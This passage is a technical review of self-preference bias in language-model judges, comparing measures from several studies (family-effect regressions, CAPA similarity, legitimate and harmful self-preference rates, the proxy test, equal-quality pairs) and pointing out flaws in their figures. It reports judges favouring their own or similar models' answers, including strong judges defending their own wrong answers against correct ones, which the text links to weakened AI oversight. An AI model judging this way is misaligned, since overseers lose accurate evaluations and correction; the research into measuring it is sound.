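A simple way to measure a judge's family preference is to subtract its average support for the other families from its support for its own. Qwen's judge gives Qwen 0.620, and the other three families share the remaining 1.380, an average of 0.460 each, so the difference is 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. Yi's judge gives Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen's judge appears strongly biased towards its own family, while Yi's appears unbiased.

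But Qwen also received more support from the other judges than Yi did. A better measure compares how different judges rate the same candidate. The other three judges give Qwen 0.544 on average, so Qwen gains 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 when a Qwen model judges. They give Yi 0.421, so Yi gains the same amount, 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076, when a Yi model judges.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | That judge's average for other families | Difference within the judge | Other judges' average for this family | Difference between judges |
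|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Some differences in the table are slightly off because of rounding.

A simple additive model shows why comparing candidates within one judge gives misleading results. Let P(j, c) be the support that judge j gives to candidate family c:

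P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the general strength of the candidate family across all four judges, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j. The four values of b add up to zero, as do the four values of γ for each judge and for each candidate. The model needs no term for generous or strict judges, because every judge has the same total to distribute.

For a family f, its own judge's support is 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. The other three candidates must balance both terms, so that judge gives them 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3 on average. Subtracting gives:

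difference within the judge = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

This contains b_f, the candidate's strength. If the candidate stays the same and the judge changes, b_f is present in every value. The other judges' average support is 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3, and subtracting gives:

difference between judges = (4/3)γ_ff

Candidate strength has dropped out. Qwen's average support over all four judges is 0.563, so b is 0.063 and γ is 0.620 − 0.563 = 0.057. Strength contributes 4/3 × 0.063 = 0.084 to Qwen's apparent bias of 0.160, and family preference contributes 0.076. Yi's average support is 0.440, so b is −0.060 and γ is again 0.057. A strength term of −0.080 hid Yi's family preference of 0.076.

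The problem affects all four families. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from pairwise results. The correlation between the measure and strength is 0.95 before the correction and −0.24 after it.

### The size of the family effect

Across the four families, judges gave their own family an average support of 0.551 and other families 0.483. The overall lift is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Differences in strength between the families can't produce this lift, because b sums to zero across the four. The lift is large enough that, when models are close, the choice of judges on a panel can change which answer wins.

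The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of choices about ties, prompts and the size of the judges, and the lift was always positive, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Repeating the judging with smaller models at higher numerical precision gave a lift of 6.6 points. Without Qwen as a judge, the lift fell to 3.7 points.

The 6.7 points may also understate the preference. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and a reversed pair adds nothing to the measured lift even if the judge has some family preference. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because selecting consistent pairs changes the mix of judges and texts. For example, Qwen's judge supplies many more consistent pairs than Gemma's, which reversed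 78.8% of its choices.

A difference between judges doesn't show which is right. A Qwen judge might overrate Qwen's answers, or the other judges might underrate them. As an outside check, two researchers in natural language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266 pairs. Awuni and colleagues added these human verdicts to a regression that predicts a judge's support from several factors, including whether the judge and candidate belong to the same family. The same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382.

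This result is weaker support than it may seem, because adding the human verdict could hardly have lowered the coefficient. All four judges vote on every pair, so the human verdict on an answer is the same for related and unrelated judges, which makes it uncorrelated with family membership by design. Comparing several judges on the same answers already controls for differences in quality. Neither that comparison nor the human verdict rules out that related judges are better at noticing real strengths in their own family's answers.

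### How much likelihood accounts for

Awuni and colleagues next measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These are perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the example about sales.

Unlike human verdicts, this measure varies between judges for the same answer, so it could explain differences between them. When the researchers added it to a regression that already included quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A judge from the same family raised the odds of support for an answer by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it. Judges also gave more support to answers that were more predictable to them, whatever the family.

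Awuni and colleagues present the 61% as descriptive, not as the share of family preference that familiarity causes. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable isn't part of the cause. Something else might also make text from the same family both easier to predict and more highly rated, and familiar text might have qualities that the judge has good reason to value.

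The remaining coefficient of 0.116 is statistically significant, so measured likelihood doesn't account for the whole family effect. Something besides familiarity could also contribute. But the likelihood of the first 400 characters is only a rough measure of how familiar a whole answer is, and a rough measure would leave some of the effect unexplained even if familiarity were the only cause.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also finds family bias after adjusting for the quality of the texts, according to Awuni and colleagues. This finding and the four corrected results are hard to explain by literal self-recognition, because the judges did not write the texts. A supporter of the recognition account could still argue that a judge mistakes a related model's writing for its own.

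### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Models from different families can resemble each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity by whether two models make the same mistakes, rather than by how they write.

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree often by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is:

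CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, then average these sums over all questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model always gives the correct option the average probability it gives to correct options, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options.

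Suppose every question has five options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.6 on average. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 for the correct option plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/4 for the four wrong ones, which is 0.40. If the observed agreement is 0.55, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

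The experiment covered 9 judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and problem-solving. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solution. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure accuracy and similarity.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect accuracy, because better models also tend to be more similar to capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation remained positive for every judge, between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the 7B model was right less often in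 the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

This extends favouritism beyond the judge's own outputs and those of its model family, but it may not show a preference for familiar wording. A judge without the solution has to rely on its own knowledge. If it mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, it will give credit to any model that gives that answer, however surprising the wording. Models that share the judge's mistakes will therefore get higher marks. Goel and colleagues' result could come from these shared errors, while the perplexity results concern how predictable the text is.

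They also caution that the correlations don't show that similarity causes higher scores. Testing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, choosing a judge from another developer will give less protection against shared errors.

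### Style, shared training data and predictability

Likelihood may be a marker for something else that judges reward. Models in one family often learn from overlapping data, which may teach them both to write in a certain way and to rate that way of writing highly. Their texts would then be predictable to one another and get high scores, even if predictability had no influence on the judge. Style could also explain why likely texts score well. Awuni and colleagues found no link between their measure of style and the judges' choices, but the measure captures broad similarity of meaning and style rather than details such as lists or cautious phrasing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and the data used in later training as factors that might be changed to reduce self-preference.

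Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model favour predictable writing. They studied two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of post-training, the process that turns a raw language model into an assistant. At each stage, the 7-billion-parameter models wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Post-training made the stories more predictable. Their surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

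Training hardly changed the judges' preferences between stories. When asked which story was better, none became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one, according to the central estimates. Both before and after training, OLMo-2's judges slightly preferred more predictable stories and Zephyr's slightly preferred less predictable ones. With only ten prompts, the data do not rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on pairs with the largest differences.

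These results count against the idea that a model that writes predictable text will automatically prefer predictable text when judging. They don't rule out that larger judges have this preference, or that it appears with other kinds of text. Short fiction may be an exception, because surprise is more likely to be a merit in creative writing than in factual answers.

Research on language bias also suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most judges favour answers in English over answers in other languages. English is usually more familiar to these models, which could explain part of the preference. In a detailed analysis of one judge comparing English and Chinese answers, perplexity and preference were modestly correlated, at about −0.3 to −0.4, but the judge still favoured English when the difference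 in perplexity was the same.

Familiarity also can't explain the effect of author labels reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, so a judge's decisions may depend on both how predictable a text is and who it is attributed to.

The most direct test of the familiarity account would vary how predictable a text is to the judge while keeping its quality the same. Awuni and colleagues recommend such an experiment, and Nik Khah and Bahreini attempted one with stories by the Zephyr models. Their methods for making stories less predictable also made some stories incoherent, and too few pairs of equal quality remained for a clean comparison.

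## Third view: most self-preference reflects quality or uncertainty

The recognition and familiarity accounts both try to explain a bias, but according to the third view, there is much less bias to explain. Researchers often conflate the two arguments for this view, which cover different cases. The first is that a judge picks its own right answers because they are better, and the second is that it picks its own wrong answers because it judges poorly on questions it gets wrong itself.

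### Strong models are often right to prefer themselves

Chen and colleagues tested the quality explanation on tasks with checkable answers. They used the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 questions from MMLU, and the Python programming tasks in MBPP+, which have automatic tests. The judges were 11 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges saw no model names and could declare a tie.

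Models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often. The correlation between task accuracy and how often a judge picked its own answer was 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+. The stronger models were also more accurate judges, so this pattern isn't necessarily a bias that grows with capability. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+.

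Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right. Using only the questions with one right answer, they calculate:

legitimate share = P(own answer is right | judge picks its own answer)

They then average this over the seven opponents. Qwen 2.5 72B, the strongest judge, had a legitimate share of 97.3% on MATH500 in the full results. (The paper's text gives 96.57%, which matches the figure for Llama 3.3 70B.) Its share was about 85% on MMLU and MBPP+. Llama 3.2 3B had shares of only 52%, 33% and 53% on the three tasks.

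A high legitimate share doesn't show that a judge is fair. Suppose a judge wrote the right answer in 97 of 100 such pairs and always picks its own answer. Its legitimate share and its judging accuracy would both be 97%. The correlation between solving and judging has the same problem. Every pair included the judge's own answer, so even a judge that always picked itself would become more accurate as it got better at the task. Testing judges on pairs of answers by two other models would separate judging skill from this advantage.

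### When the judge is wrong and its opponent is right

The cases that could reveal a bias are those where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. Chen and colleagues measure how often the judge still picks itself:

harmful rate = P(judge picks its own answer | own answer is wrong and the other is right)

Qwen 2.5 72B's harmful rate, the share of pairs in which it preferred its own answer when only the other was right, was 86% on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Yet it judged correctly in 92.4% of all MATH500 pairs with one right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer errors but tend to prefer their own answers more often when they are wrong. They see a danger for AI oversight, since a strong judge could reject a correction when its own answer is wrong. Letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced the harmful rate.

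The trend with capability is uneven. On MATH500 the harmful rate rises from 57.5% for Qwen 2.5 3B to 86.2% for the 72B model, but the four Llama judges stay between 29.5% and 39.4%, with no clear link to size. On MBPP+ the overall correlation is weak.

The harmful rate also depends heavily on the opponent. On MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B always picked its own wrong answer against five of the seven opponents, but did so only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. On MMLU, the rate was 100% against Llama 3.2 1B and 20.7% against GPT-4o. A very small model may reach the right option by luck or explain it badly, which may lead a judge to reject its answer. The harmful rate therefore partly measures how convincing the opponent's right answers are.

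The published figures also contain a contradiction. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B has both a legitimate share and a harmful rate of 100%. By the formulas, a legitimate share of 100% means the model never picked its own wrong answer over a right one, while a harmful rate of 100% means it always did. Chen and colleagues may have handled ties differently in the two calculations. Either way, the exact percentages may be unreliable.

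### Tasks without a single right answer

*Beyond the Surface* extends the comparison with quality to open-ended tasks. It uses 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests to a chatbot), a German-to-English translation test, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Three models that don't serve as judges in the main tests (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) supply the gold labels by majority vote.

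The method assumes that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus any bias towards it. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. A judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average gap:

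DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus its win rate under the gold labels. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, but its win rate under the gold labels was 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama as judge gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold labels would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

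Larger models generally had DBG scores closer to zero. When Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant did not increase the bias. In one comparison, the score was 25.6 points for the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for the assistant version. The researchers recommend larger models as judges.

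A judge with a small DBG score can still be biased, because the same b has less effect when the answers differ greatly in quality. If b is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, a DBG of 12 points. If δ is 2, it rises from 0.88 to 0.92, only 4 points. The score also can't exceed the difference between 100% and the gold win rate. The gold labels gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B a win rate of 92.4% against Llama 3.1 70B, so its DBG score, which was 0.6 points, could not have exceeded 7.6.

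The researchers compared the gold labels with human judgments on 100 pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. The larger model's win rate was 66% by the gold labels and 63% by the human judgments. The two agreed on 74% of individual pairs, compared with about 54% expected from independent choices at those win rates. The labels are therefore more reliable for estimating an average win rate than for identifying the better answer in a given pair.

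### How the two results fit together

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models defend their errors more, while *Beyond the Surface* finds less bias in larger models. A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how both can be true. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer in those pairs, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average in the pairs where its own answer is worse. Then:

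Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The term (1 − Acc) · ILSP is the credit the judge gives its own worse answers, and Acc · (1 − LSP) is the credit it fails to give its better ones.

Suppose Acc is 0.6, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.5. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the missing credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. A direct calculation gives the same result. The judge's average support for its own answers is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is 0.14 more than the 0.60 its answers deserve. The DBG score estimates this difference.

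Two more invented judges show how the total can mislead.

| Invented judge | Acc | LSP | ILSP | Unearned credit | Missing credit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.140 |
| Weak model that guesses | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.400 |
| Strong model that defends its errors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The weak model has by far the largest total bias, although it has no preference. Any judge that guesses has a total bias of 0.5 − Acc, which is large and positive if it usually writes the worse answer. The strong model has a total bias close to zero because it is rarely wrong, but it gives its own wrong answers a probability of 0.80.

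Looking only at ILSP avoids the effect of how often the judge is wrong, but it still can't distinguish a judge that is guessing from one that is biased.

### The proxy test

To distinguish guessing from bias, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers. They compare the judge to a student who could not solve an exam question and so is likely to choose badly between two solutions to it.

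The test starts with a question on which the judge's own answer lost to an answer by an opponent. The researchers find other models' answers to the same question that also lost to that opponent. These are the proxy responses. The judge then compares each proxy response with the opponent's answer, and the researchers subtract:

surplus(x) = s(own answer, opponent's answer) − s(proxy response, opponent's answer)

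Here s is the probability the judge gives to the first answer in brackets on question x, averaged over both orders. If there are several proxies, the researchers average their scores. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 0.55 and two wrong answers by other models 0.50 and 0.44 has a surplus of 0.55 − 0.47 = 0.08. A paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched measurements, then shows whether the average surplus is reliably above zero.

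Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the experiments from Chen and colleagues and from *Beyond the Surface*, to Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, and to reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng used. They tested 16 models on nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

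Two large judges on MATH500 show how the test works.

| Judge | Examples | Support for own wrong answers | Support for other models' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 points |

The judges gave similar support to other models' wrong answers. Llama gave its own wrong answers no more support than that, while Qwen supported its own by 20 points more. Poor judgment could explain all of Llama's votes for itself, but not all of Qwen's.

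Qwen's 54.1% and the 86% from Chen and colleagues are different measures of the same judge on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues count verdicts, so a vote for the judge's own answer counts as 1 whether the judge was nearly certain or only leaning towards it. Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities behind the votes. The two studies also combine opponents differently. Chen and colleagues weight all seven opponents equally, including the five against which the rate was 100%, even though a strong model rarely loses to weak opponents. The 54.1% is an average over 20 examples. It would rise to about 65% if the six opponents in Roytburg and colleagues' detailed results were weighted equally, so opponents that supplied more examples apparently counted for more.

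### What the 89.6% means

The 89.6% figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions for each judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Including them would raise it above 93%. In their lay summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Roytburg and colleagues instead say that true self-preference was absent in 89.6% of reported instances. An average reduction of 89.6% doesn't imply this, and half of the findings remained significant.

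The percentage also makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. If a judge gives other models' wrong answers 0.50 and its own 0.80, the surplus is 30 points, which is a strong preference, but by this calculation 62.5% of its self-preference has disappeared. Even a judge that always picked itself and otherwise guessed would show a 50% reduction. This happens because the original rate includes the score of about 50% that a judge with no preference would get by guessing.

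The surplus in percentage points is more informative. Across the 11 judges, it averages 2.0 points on MATH500, 4.4 on MBPP+ and 6.9 on MMLU, but it varies widely between judges. On MMLU, the surplus of the Qwen 2.5 models rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. Among the Llama models, it rises from −12.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the 11 judges have a significant surplus on MMLU and on MBPP+, but only two do on MATH500.

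The test can reverse the ranking of judges by bias. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold labels from *Beyond the Surface*, so the two papers' results can be compared directly for the Qwen 2.5 models that judged their own AlpacaEval answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Judge | DBG score | Support for own worse answers | Support for other models' worse answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
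| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 41.7 points | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.6 points | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The 0.5B model's DBG score indicates extreme bias, but the proxy test shows that the model was close to guessing, regardless of who wrote the answers. The larger models usually rejected worse answers, but less often when the answers were their own. Poor judgment therefore explains the apparent bias of weak judges well, but only partly explains that of strong judges.

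Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the text gives a fall from 49% to 3.2%, while the main table gives 39.1% and a surplus of 6.8 points. The table is more likely to be right, because the results for the four individual opponents range from 38.8% to 41.5% before the correction and from 5.2 to 14.8 points after it, and no average of these could produce the text's figures. The text also reports five MATH500 judges with a zero or negative surplus, while the table shows seven.

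### Whether the proxies are a fair comparison

Strong models make few errors, so the test has the least data on the judges for which the question matters most. Qwen 2.5 72B's surplus on MATH500 was measured on only 20 examples, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. A small sample can also hide a real bias. Qwen 2.5 7B's surplus of 9.4 points on 29 examples narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The reading comprehension results are more precise. Llama 4 Scout had a surplus of 6.5 points on 2,146 examples, while two smaller judges had negative surpluses.

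A more serious problem is that two answers can both lose to the same opponent without being equally bad. A strong judge's losing answers may be almost as good as the opponent's, while the proxy responses may come from weaker models and be clearly worse. The judge would then be right to give its own answers more support. For a weak judge, the proxies would tend to be better than its own answers, which would push the surplus below zero. These differences in quality could produce the same rise in surplus with model size even if no judge were biased towards its own answers.

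Roytburg and colleagues respond that the win rates of judges and their proxies are strongly correlated (0.85). They also repeated the test on MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU using only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They describe the results as consistent, but the surplus of the strongest judges fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, only the result for Qwen 2.5 72B is clearly above zero.

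Errors in model-made gold labels can have a similar effect on subjective tasks. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time, and a judge's own answers are better than the opponent's in 60% of pairs. The labels will mark the judge's answer as worse in 44% of pairs (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), but in 27% of those pairs (0.12 / 0.44) it is actually better. For a weaker proxy model whose answers are better in only 20% of pairs, the corresponding figure is 6%. A perfect judge would therefore show a surplus of 21 points without any bias. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the test compares answers to the same questions and the label errors may overlap. The three gold judges agreed only moderately well, with kappa values (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.60 and 0.68.

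The news summaries probably show the mismatch in the other direction. When the gold labels marked GPT-4's own summaries as worse, GPT-4 still gave them an average probability of 49% on CNN/DailyMail and 47% on XSUM. It gave the proxies' worse summaries 67% and 70%, so the surpluses are −17.8 and −22.8 points. GPT-4 is unlikely to be this biased against its own writing, given how strongly it preferred it in the original experiment. The proxies were newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and probably wrote better summaries even when they lost. The gold labels came from GPT-5.2, which has the same developer as GPT-4 and may have similar preferences. These results don't refute Panickssery and colleagues, but they show that GPT-4 gave probabilities near 50% to its own summaries that the gold labels marked as worse.

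A surplus can also arise when a judge repeats its own error while grading and so prefers any answer that contains it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the proxy responses that had the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Qwen 2.5 72B's average surplus over the three tasks fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, as expected if repeated mistakes explain part of it. But Qwen 2.5 32B's surplus barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points. Repeated mistakes can't explain why those two judges favour their own version of the same wrong answer.

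### Whether the test also removes familiarity

If a proxy response is as predictable to the judge as the judge's own answer, familiarity raises the support for both equally and cancels out in the subtraction. A judge that rewarded all familiar text equally could then pass the test. If the judge's own answer is more predictable than the proxy's, part of the effect of familiarity stays in the surplus. Roytburg and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so their results can't show how much of this effect the test removes.

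They checked whether proxies from the judge's own family affected the results. Awuni and colleagues found that judges give extra support to models from their own family, so these proxies could hide some of the bias. Leaving them out made little difference. Family preference is therefore unlikely to hide a large surplus, but models from different families can also write in similar ways.

The proxy test is therefore a good way to check whether a judge gives its own answers special treatment, but it is a poor test of fairness. A developer choosing a judge for a leaderboard would want to know whether it overrates models that write like it, and subtracting the support for similar models could remove that bias from the result.

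The surplus doesn't identify a cause either, since it could come from recognition, from the judge's greater familiarity with its own text, or from remaining differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* offers another clue from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input. Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant version each gave more attention to its own answers than the other model gave them. But the paper examined only this pair of models and did not test whether changing the attention would change the verdict.

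### Uncertain judges and confident errors

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the votes that the proxy test removes to uncertainty. They measure it by the entropy of a vote:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the judge gives to one of the two answers. Entropy is 1 when the judge is undecided (p = 0.5) and falls to 0 when it is certain. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were more uncertain when their own answer was the worse one than they were on other questions. On questions where a judge's own answer was worse, its average entropy when judging itself correlated strongly with its entropy when judging proxies (0.85). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference is unlikely to be the source of the uncertainty.

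Equal entropy doesn't rule out self-preference, however. If a judge gives its own wrong answers a probability of 0.8 and other models' wrong answers 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases, even though the judge favors its own answers by 60 percentage points.

Some errors in the data are also too confident to be guesses. When Mistral 7B had the right answer on MATH500 and Qwen 2.5 72B did not, Qwen gave its own answer an average probability of 99.6%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 95%, so neither authorship nor indecision explains much of this error. In comparisons with GPT-3.5, Qwen gave its own wrong answers 96.5% and other models' wrong answers only about 58%. These figures rest on very few examples, but they suggest that the same judge can make confident errors regardless of who wrote the answer in some comparisons and favour its own answers in others.

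## How much bias remains in recent judges once quality is controlled

Most of the judges in the proxy test date from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not hold for newer models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover judges such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3, and each controls for quality in a different way. Their estimates of the remaining bias differ in size and, for some judges, in direction.

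### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about equal quality, so a fair judge would have little reason to prefer its own answer. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

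Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders and without author names. A pair counts as a vote for itself only if the judge picks its own answer both times. The share of such pairs is the PIR (probabilistic inclination ratio). For the baseline, called Null-PIR, the judge compares equal answers by two other models. The researchers designate one of them as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. Then:

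bias = PIR − Null-PIR

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of 1,311 pairs and picked the target in 43.4% of 890 baseline pairs. Its bias is the difference between these rates, +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred the other model's answer. It picked its own in only 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2% of baseline pairs, so its bias is −0.229.

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Bias |
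|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were near zero. Sampling error can't explain the extremes, because the 95% confidence intervals are 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude.

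The researchers also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen judges picked the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers were not clearly more or less biased.

### How equal the pairs are

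The method depends on the outside judges, whose scores correlate at only 0.658. Their scores for the same answer differ by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 points allowed between "equal" answers. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groupings matched the automatic labels of "equal" or "unequal" for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose mostly close cases for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher.

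Errors in the scores can create apparent bias in both directions. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, the answers matched with them are better than Claude's, so Claude would seem biased against itself even if it judged fairly. Random errors matter too, because when a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is probably better. Strong models will therefore seem to favour themselves and weak models to disfavour themselves. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the outside judges' families from the test, but Google makes both Gemini and Gemma.

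Other judges' verdicts on the same answers could help settle this. If they also reject Claude's answers, the outside scores are probably too high, but if only Claude rejects them, its negative bias is real. Awuni and colleagues made this comparison for model families, but the main results here don't include it.

### What the baseline removes

Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to cancel a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but the formula doesn't do this. Their definition includes every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer once as the target. If the judge picks the same winner in both orders, it picks the target in exactly one of these two cases. If it reverses its choice, it picks the target in neither. So if c is the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent:

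Null-PIR = c / 2

The study apparently used a sample of the possible pairs, but the result is the same on average if the targets are random. The baseline therefore depends only on the judge's consistency. Suppose LongCat writes long answers and also favors long answers when judging. This preference raises its PIR but doesn't change the baseline, so it counts as self-preference.

The formula also shows how position bias hides self-preference. If a judge is equally consistent on pairs with and without its own answers, its PIR can't exceed c, and its bias must lie between −c/2 and +c/2. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on only about 1.4% of baseline pairs, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 0.007 in either direction, and its near-zero score is not evidence of fairness.

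Dividing the PIR by c gives the share of a judge's consistent choices that went to its own answers. This share is 85% for LongCat, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Llama 3.3 70B. By this measure, Claude and Llama disfavour their own answers about equally, although their published scores are −0.229 and −0.151.

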